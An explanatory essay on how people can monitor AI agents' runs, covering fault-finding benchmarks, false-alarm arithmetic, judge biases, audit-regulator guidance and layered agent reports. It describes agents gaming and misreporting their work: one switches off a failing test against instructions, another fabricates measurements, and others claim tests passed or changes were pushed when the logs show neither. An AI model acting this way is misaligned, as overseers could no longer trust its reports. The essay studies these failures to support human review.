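The 99.0% is impressive, but refusals are fairly easy to recognize, and only one researcher labeled the runs. The researchers also tested the revised scanner on the labeled runs that had prompted the revision, when a fresh sample would have been a better test.

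Some questions about the invoice agent don't need a language model. An ordinary program can check whether the payment file came from the right year. To find out whether the agent guessed any exchange rates, the software could pick out the passages that mention a foreign currency and ask a model whether the agent looked up each rate. The model should give the line number of its evidence, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

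### How well do models find faults?

Finding the mistake that ruined a run is harder than spotting a refusal. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 traces of agents doing research or fixing software. Human experts marked 841 errors in them, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. AI models then had to identify the location and type of each error. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Models did worse on longer traces, and some traces were too long for them to process.

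Newer models did only slightly better at first. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tools for searching the same traces, and the models scored 14.3% and 13.3%. They tended to settle on the first plausible fault. When the researchers prompted them three more times to look for evidence they had not yet examined, the scores rose to 20.7% and 15.2%. Even then, Opus had read only about 24,000 tokens of each trace, while the median trace had 100,000.

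On short traces, where the models already had most of the evidence, more prompting often made them switch to a wrong answer.

Madvil, Dym and colleagues report much higher scores on TRAIL in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). Their software has GPT-5.4 judge each step separately, then checks the run as a whole. It scored 61.6% on the research traces and 63.8% on the software ones. GPT-5.4 scored 14.6% and 1.4% when it read each trace in one go.

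Breaking up the trace clearly helps, but these figures should be read with caution. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation software. They define the score as the share of reported errors that are correct, so a program could score well by reporting a few obvious errors and missing the rest. On another measure they give, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes missed errors but ignores location, the improvement was smaller, from 0.43 to 0.55 on the research traces and from 0.50 to 0.70 on the software ones.

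Another 2025 benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The software has to identify the decisive step, where the mistake that caused the failure first appeared. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that accuracy in the original study was 25.5% on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, have since reached 47.6% and 34.5%. They have a small open model read the trace and look for steps that produce unusual activity inside the model. A late step that builds on the original mistake often looks worse than the mistake itself, so their method shifts some of the suspicion back to the earlier steps it drew on. The 34.5% figure comes from test sets of only about 29 runs.

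Longer runs remain difficult. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, assembled 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 recorded steps.

| Failed runs | Earlier method, exact step | Newer method, exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated teams | 25.5% | 47.6% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 8.8% | 34.5% |
| LongRCA Bench | 13.2% | 24.1% |

The LongRCA figures come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly cheap model, so stronger models may do better. People also find the task hard. When two annotators independently reviewed the same long run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements before the testing. An answer a few steps off would still save a reviewer a lot of reading, and the newer method came within five steps of the right answer in 37.4% of runs.

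Short runs with artificial faults are much easier for software to diagnose. *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 failed runs, averaging only 7.5 steps, each made by inserting a fault into a run that had succeeded. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because software already identifies nearly all of their faults. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of how well the same software would handle a trace of several hundred steps.

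### Failures that raise no error

In Who&When and LongRCA Bench, the input to the software includes the fact that the run failed. The finance manager doesn't know whether her agent's run failed, because the agent may misread a file, raise no error and send her a fluent report.

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, tried to detect such failures in two systems, one for analyzing the stock market and one for research and writing. Their software used 16 features of each run, such as the number of steps, the tokens used and the time taken, and mostly ignored what the agents wrote. The best method classified 98% of the stock-market runs and 95% of the research runs correctly. A method that learned only from normal runs classified 96% and 90% correctly.

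These results are less useful than they look. More than 60% of the runs were faulty, far more than a company would tolerate. The researchers also counted a run as faulty if it used any agent or tool more than once, so a program that counts steps had an advantage. The faulty runs it missed were mostly short ones that looked normal even though an agent had taken the wrong path. A run in which an agent opens last year's payment file would probably look just as normal.

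Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents that often gave up and politely passed the customer to a person. Their detector measures how far the model's internal activity departs from its activity in successful runs. Given one failed run and one successful run, it ranked the failed one as more suspicious 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For failures without a tool error, the figure was 62.4%.

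A language model that read the transcripts did worse. It called 99% of the runs failures, and its ranking of them was no better than chance. This was a mid-sized open model, Mistral-24B, but Naagarajan and Streif cite another 2026 study in which none of five judge models exceeded 65% on a similar benchmark, whatever the prompt. Their own detector needs access to a model's internal activity, which a company that rents a closed model usually can't see.

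### Why most alarms are false

Even good software raises many false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs and 1% of them, or 100, are faulty. The software catches 90% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 90 faulty runs and 495 sound ones, and misses the other 10 faulty runs. People still have to check the 585 flagged runs.

The software classifies 95% of the runs correctly, but only 15% of the runs it flags are faulty. It still helps a great deal, because people check 585 runs instead of 10,000. They may also check them better, because faults are more common among the flagged runs and people miss fewer targets when targets are less rare.

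Most such software gives each run a score and flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but also flags more runs without faults, which people then have to check. The table adds two other settings, with invented detection rates and an assumed review time of six minutes per flagged run.

| Threshold | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Faults missed | Hours of checking |
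|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 99 | 40 | 16 |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 10 | 59 |
| Low | 98 | 1,980 | 2 | 208 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 30 more faults for about 43 extra hours, or $85 per fault at $60 an hour. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches only eight more, at about $1,120 each. If a wrong match costs the company $1,000, only the first move is worthwhile. The company could still use the low threshold for its largest payments, where a mistake costs more.

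The table assumes that people recognize every faulty run they receive. If they recognize only 80%, they find 72 of the 100 faults at the middle setting.

Naagarajan and Streif's measurements are less favorable than the invented figures. When the detector's threshold was set to flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of the alarms were genuine if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did. These percentages imply that the detector caught about 63% of the failures. In 10,000 runs with 100 failures, a reviewer would have to check about 1,050 alarms to find 63 of them. A random sample of 1,050 runs would contain ten or eleven failures.

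They conclude that such software should rank runs for people to review, without replacing the review. The manager could then start with the most suspicious run and work down the list until she runs out of time. For live monitoring, *CatchBench* (2026) instead sets a limit on false alarms and tests how well software predicts failures within it.

### Length and polish can mislead software too

Researchers noticed early on that language models used as judges tended to prefer longer answers. This bias affected AlpacaEval, a test in which one model compares the answers of others, so they developed a version that adjusts the results for length. Dubois and colleagues still warned about the bias in 2026, and added that judges sometimes favor their own writing or that of similar models. They recommend measuring these biases statistically on the logs a company wants to check, because the size of the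 biases varies between datasets.

In one of Madvil and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find two airflow measurements in a YouTube video, couldn't find them, and made them up. A judge model looking only at the last step wrote that the answer met every formatting requirement and correctly represented the measurements, but gave the step only 2 points out of 5. A separate check of the whole run found that none of the agent's evidence supported the numbers.

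The length of a trace can help identify a failed run, but not reliably. In Naagarajan and Streif's airline tests, failed runs tended to be longer, and ranking runs by length alone put the failed one first 74.0% of the time. In the retail tests, it did so only 45.6% of the time. When they removed the statistical effect of length from their detector's scores, its overall result fell from 78.7% to 67.9%.

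They also tested a detector that compares a run's text with that of successful runs. It scored 80.5% when GPT-4o played the customer, but only 54.7% when another model did.

A company could test its scanner by taking 50 runs with known faults and adding a confident paragraph to each about how carefully the agent had checked its work. If the scanner then misses faults it had caught before, the company could remove the agent's commentary and have the scanner read only the files, amounts and tool results. However, agents sometimes admit in their commentary that they guessed, and the scanner would miss those admissions.

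### Who checks the software?

People look at the flagged runs anyway, so false alarms are easy to count. Missed faults are harder to count because they are in runs nobody opened. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling those runs as well.

In the 10,000-run example, the software leaves 9,415 runs unflagged. Suppose the manager has an accountant check 300 of them at random, and he finds no faults. She can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged runs are faulty, which could still mean as many as 94 missed faults. The true number is 10, and a sample of 300 would most likely contain none of them. To bring the upper limit down to about 19, the accountant would have to check about 1,500 runs without finding a fault.

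The company can get an answer sooner by planting faults, which can also be used to test human reviewers. If it plants 100 and the software catches 90, the software probably detects between 82% and 95% of faults of that kind. Here too, the planted faults need to resemble real ones.

Either test also depends on people getting the right answer themselves. The annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study often disagreed about where a run had gone wrong, so a scanner that disagrees with one person's label may not be mistaken. The accountant avoids much of this difficulty if he matches the sampled invoices again from the original records, since he only has to decide whether the result is correct. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests explanations of a failure by replaying the run instead of using human labels. An explanation gets credit if acting on it changes the outcome, though the step it identifies may not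 be where the problem started.

A second AI model can help by marking cases where it disagrees with the first. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two programs can miss the same faults. On Pathak and colleagues' stock-market runs, the best method missed 13 faults, and the method trained only on normal runs also missed all 13.

The company would have to repeat these tests whenever it changes the scanner's model, and probably whenever it changes the agent. Naagarajan and Streif found that their detector needed fresh examples of successful runs for each new agent. They also recommend keeping a record of the alerts, because someone could use such a detector to find failed runs and quietly delete them.

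## How much should an agent's report contain?

The finance manager still has to read something when she opens any run the software flags. Auditors face a similar problem, and Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, has recently advised them on how much to write down when an AI tool did part of the work and how closely to review the result.

### What the regulator tells auditors who use AI

In *AI in audit* (June 2025), the FRC, an audit regulator, warns that over-documentation can divert time and resources from work that would do more for audit quality. It suggests that firms keep a central record of how they developed and tested each tool. The file for a particular audit then needs only a brief description of the tool, its version, what the team put into it, why they thought it suitable and how they used the results. A firm can keep more of the record centrally for tools it uses more widely.

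The FRC also accepts that auditors may write less about a language model if they use it to research a client's business and then check all its output against the cited sources. They may not need to document a tool that only drafts papers or answers questions about the firm's methods, provided an experienced auditor could understand the audit without that record.

An explanation of only a few words can help auditors decide what to check next, as one of the FRC's examples shows. An AI tool looks for signs of fraud in a company's accounting entries and shows which features made each flagged entry unusual. It flags some entries because their amounts are unusual for their description. The auditors find that these amounts are correct, so they look at the unflagged entries with the same description and discover that those have the wrong description.

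### How closely should a person review the output?

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) followed in March. It advises that a firm can reasonably review a tool's output less extensively if the tool has consistently done well in tests and staff know how to use it. The firm may need to review more if auditors write their own prompts, because it can't test those in advance.

The FRC expects a reviewer to judge whether the output is complete, accurate and consistent with what she knows about the client. She may need to form her own view to compare it with. For example, she might review an AI's list of risks by drawing up her own, which is much harder to do without thinking than clicking "approve".

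Two hypothetical cases show how the amount of review can vary. In one, a tool summarizes the minutes of a company's board meetings and cites the passage behind each point. The auditor still has to read the minutes. In the other, a more complicated tool scores contracts for the risk that the company recorded its revenue wrongly, and auditors test every contract above a certain score. The auditors check that the overall selection fits what they know about the company, rather than reviewing each score, and the tool refers uncertain cases to them.

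The more complicated tool gets less review because the firm relies on its tests of the tool, and because auditors examine the selected contracts anyway. The firm doubted that current models were consistent enough for auditors to skip reading the minutes.

Parts of this advice need more evidence. The FRC suggests that a tool could explain its output by including its chain of thought, but in Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full reasoning caught no more wrong answers than people who saw none of it. The FRC also assumes that a model will invent less if it has to cite a source for everything. This is plausible, but the guidance includes no measurements to support it.

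Daniel Clark, who chairs a technology board at ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, complained in its article *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) that the guidance gave only one paragraph to automation bias, the tendency to believe what a machine produces. The FRC mentions it in several places but never at length, so he has a point about the emphasis.

### Will permission to write less change anything?

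Also in March 2026, the FRC published Practice Note 28, its guidance on scaling audits to smaller companies. According to Scott's *Audit Practice Note 28* (2026), the guidance directs auditors to document significant matters and key judgments, not every detail of their procedures. But it doesn't change any requirement, and Scott still advises firms to consider what their file reviewers will expect.

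*Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment* (2026) summarizes the 23 responses the FRC received to its draft. Most commonly, respondents supported the idea with reservations, and many doubted that guidance alone would change how auditors work. The accountants' body ICAEW gave a reason in its *Guidance for Audits of Smaller and/or Less Complex Entities* (2025): "Practitioners will always do more if doing less exposes them to regulatory censure."

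ICAEW also disputed that auditors were adding much work of their own accord. It saw little evidence of this and blamed the length and complexity of the auditing standards. It noted that audit software can produce many screens for a very small company, and that auditors answer most of them with "not applicable". ICAEW wanted the FRC to state what auditors do *not* need to do.

The FRC stood by its standards, but it added examples to the note, cut wording that might encourage excessive documentation and consulted the people who inspect these audits. It also conceded that the note might not reduce costs much by itself. After publication, the auditor Steve Collings told the journalist Richard Crump that he expected many of his colleagues to keep using checklists because they fear disciplinary action.

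These are predictions, and nobody has yet measured whether files got shorter. Still, a company that wants brief reports from its agents should probably take ICAEW's advice and list what the agents can leave out. It also has to make sure nobody punishes a manager for accepting a short report.

### A report in layers

To apply the experienced-auditor test to an agent, the company has to decide who the competent stranger is. For a software change, it would be a programmer who knows that kind of program but didn't see the run. She needs to understand what the agent did, found and concluded, but she doesn't need all of it in one document. The company could give her a record with three layers:

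1. A short report covers the result, significant judgments, departures from instructions, failed attempts, checks and remaining doubts.
2. Each claim in the report links to the evidence for it.
3. The complete trace, recorded by the software around the agent, sits underneath.

In *Building a Better Auditor*, Kuhn (2025) suggests that internal auditors ask whether a passage concerns the risk under review or only describes a process. If it only describes a process, they may be writing too much. By that test, an agent's "opened the supplier file and searched it" belongs in the trace rather than the report.

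Coding agents already write short reports, but not of this kind. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared agents' final messages with the logs of more than 5,000 real programming sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the session's actions. About a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as "all tests pass", and only 5% identified something the agent had not done.

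### One software change, three records

Suppose the finance manager's company asks a coding agent to stop its payment program from paying the same invoice twice. The instructions tell the agent to leave the existing tests alone. It takes 60 steps, and its work has three faults:

- The new code ignores punctuation in invoice numbers, because staff type them inconsistently. It therefore treats invoices 1-23 and 12-3 from the same supplier as one invoice and refuses to pay the second.
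- The change broke refunds. The agent switched off the test that would have shown this, because it kept failing.
- If two copies of an invoice arrive at the same moment, the program pays both, because it checks each one before it has recorded the other payment.

A programmer has 15 minutes to review the change. She would normally also read the new code, but this comparison covers only what she could learn from the record.

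| Fault | Raw trace | Completed template | Layered report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored punctuation | Probably missed | Missed | Found |
| Refund test switched off | Found if she opens the last test result | Missed | Found |
| Two copies at once | Probably missed | Missed | Probably missed |

She could read about 6% of a raw 75,000-token trace in 15 minutes, so she would do better to search it. The last test result shows that 212 tests passed and one didn't run. She can conclude that the agent tested its work and that someone should explain the missing test. But the decision about punctuation never raised an error, so she has no reason to look for it.

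The template has a dozen boxes, including "Tests run: yes", "Failures: none" and "Risks considered: yes". The answer about failures is true of the final run because the agent had switched off the failing test. She finishes reading in two minutes and can judge only whether the form is complete. She has 13 minutes left but can't tell from the form what to check.

A layered report might contain the following, with each step number linked to the trace:

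- Result: the program refuses an invoice if it has already paid one with the same supplier and number (steps 33 to 40).
- Judgment: numbers that differ only in punctuation count as the same, because staff type them inconsistently (step 41).
- Departure: the agent switched off a refund test that kept failing, although the instructions said to leave the tests alone (step 47).
- Failed attempt: comparing numbers without suppliers blocked genuine invoices (step 27).
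- Checks: 212 tests passed and one did not run (step 58).
- Doubt: the agent has not tried the change on invoices from the old accounting system.

She can read this in about a minute and spend the rest of her time on steps 41 and 47. She can then send the change back with two specific requests. The report doesn't mention simultaneous copies because the agent never thought of them. She might think of them herself, but a clear list of problems could also make her feel that she had found everything.

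The example assumes that the agent disclosed the first two faults, which favors the layered report. If the agent had left out the decision about punctuation, she would probably have missed that fault too.

### What have experiments found?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare these three formats on the same runs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study of a web-browsing agent comes closest.

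| Format | Wrong results recognized | Right results recognized | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The layered report borrows from the last two formats. The results are some evidence that stating assumptions helps more than providing links alone, but each format was tested on only three tasks, and the tasks differed between formats. Participants also took longer when given the requirements and assumptions, and went back to the full trace more often.

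Participants liked the agent's original, detailed display least overall, but those who ranked the formats for checking put it first. This supports keeping the full trace available underneath a shorter report. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which the report could include in a section on remaining doubts.

A layered report could still turn out like the display these researchers built next, which saved time without clearly improving accuracy.

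Other studies mostly test how quickly people can look things up. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' runs using two displays, one of them new. With the new display, they were 74 seconds faster on questions about the files an agent had produced and 59 seconds faster on questions about how it had spent its time. Such a display would help the programmer find the last test result, but only if she already knew to look for it.

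*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) has a better design for testing reports, although its reviewers are AI models. Five models reviewed an assistant's recommendations on 19 tasks, where each recommendation was either correct or contained a planted error. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and changed only the trace. One version included a false claim that the assistant had checked the requirement its recommendation broke. The researchers also measured how well a reviewer told good work from bad separately from how readily it rejected work in general. A company could run a similar test with people by giving different reviewers the same runs in different formats.

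### What if the agent leaves out the wrong things?

A layered report depends on the agent to recognize what is significant. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* suggests that agents may be worst at this when they change course. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than its actions. The measure is crude, because it compares only the order of six broad types of action, and it doesn't show that the reports were false. But the finding is a good reason not to rely on the agent alone to list its departures from the plan.

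Software can fill in part of the report from the log by listing every test that didn't run, every file the agent changed outside the agreed folder and every command that is hard to undo. Only 0.3% of actions in the study matched a pattern for irreversible commands, or about one action in every five runs of 60 steps, so listing them all would hardly lengthen the reports. But a simple program wouldn't recognize the decision about punctuation as important, so the agent still has to report judgments of that kind.

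To learn what agents leave out of their reports, the company can check a random sample of runs. Someone reads the whole trace and writes down what she considers significant before she opens the report. If the company has 1,000 runs a year and she checks 20 at four hours each, the work takes 80 hours. If one report in ten omits something significant, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one such report, provided she recognizes the omission. The trace must come from a log that the agent can't edit. Otherwise, she may be comparing two of the agent's own accounts.

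Choosing only the thinnest reports for these checks would not work well, because a thin report is a weak sign of trouble. Reports on code that developers later changed or removed omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than other reports did.

### Do the links support the claims?

A claim can link to a real step that doesn't support it. In one session from the same study, an agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such action. If the first agent had linked its claim to one of its searches, a reviewer who didn't open the link would have thought the claim was supported.

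*HANSEL* (2026) gives a similar example from web browsing. An agent's summary describes a product that meets all the user's conditions, although the agent had failed to apply the right filters. Seeing evidence can itself reassure people. One participant in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted a wrong answer because there was supporting evidence for every criterion they thought of.

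Having another AI model check the links may not solve this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* reports a test on 99 claims that simple rules couldn't match to the log. A model judged that the log supported 66 of them, while a person reading the same logs found support for only 36. The model was too lenient with these claims, though easier-to-match claims would probably have done better.

An ordinary program can check some claims more reliably. "All tests pass" should link to a test run from after the last code change, with no tests skipped. If the log contains no such run, the program can mark the claim as unverified. For other claims, the reviewer could open the links that matter most to her decision, plus one or two at random each time.

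### When a good format becomes a form

People who know that a report should have six parts may fill in all six even when they have nothing to put in some of them. British audit guidance shows how hard it is to give examples without creating a template. The Auditing Practices Board's *Practice Note 26 (Revised)* (2009) included example documents for audits of smaller companies and stressed that they were not mandatory. The FRC (2018) withdrew the note, partly because it considered example documentation incompatible with principles-based standards.

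The draft of Practice Note 28 again included extracts from a sample audit file. Respondents commented at length on what these should have contained, and the FRC deleted the extracts because they distracted from the principles. Auditors' published reports to shareholders have had a similar problem since rules introduced in 2013 required more detail. According to CPIA, a British organization concerned with auditing, readers have questioned whether some of that detail has become standardized and repetitive.

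An agent can fill in a form even faster than an auditor can. If the report always has a heading for significant judgments, the agent will probably find something to put there. It would be better to show a heading only when there is something to report. Software can check the log for simple cases, such as whether any tests were skipped, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess whether a missing heading means there was nothing to report.

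The company could also check every few months which parts of the report people use. It could consider deleting any heading that has never led anyone to open a link, ask a question or reject the work. But a warning about deleted records might be useful only once in several years, so the company could drop it from the ordinary report and have software send an alert when records are deleted.

### More detail where mistakes cost more

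Not every run needs a layered report. The amount of detail can depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it.

| Work | What the agent reports | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting names for meeting rooms | The result and a link to the trace | Checks the occasional run |
| Changing the payment program before release | A layered report | Reads the report and opens the important links |
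| Paying suppliers or deleting records | A plan before acting and a layered report afterwards | Approves the plan and checks the result independently |

A mistake can become harder to undo with time. A company can easily reverse a change to its payment program until the program pays someone, so the programmer should review the change before release.

Good test results can justify less review, as the FRC advises for audit tools. If random checks of several hundred similar changes have found few faults, the programmer might open fewer links. The company should return to closer review if it gives the agent a different kind of work or installs a new model. The FRC similarly suggests that firms consider recertifying a tool after such changes.

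The company should base the level of detail in an agent's report on what a change could affect rather than the length of the change. The rule about punctuation might take up a single line of code, yet it could stop the company from paying genuine invoices. Managers may be tempted to classify work as low-risk to save time, especially if the change is small.
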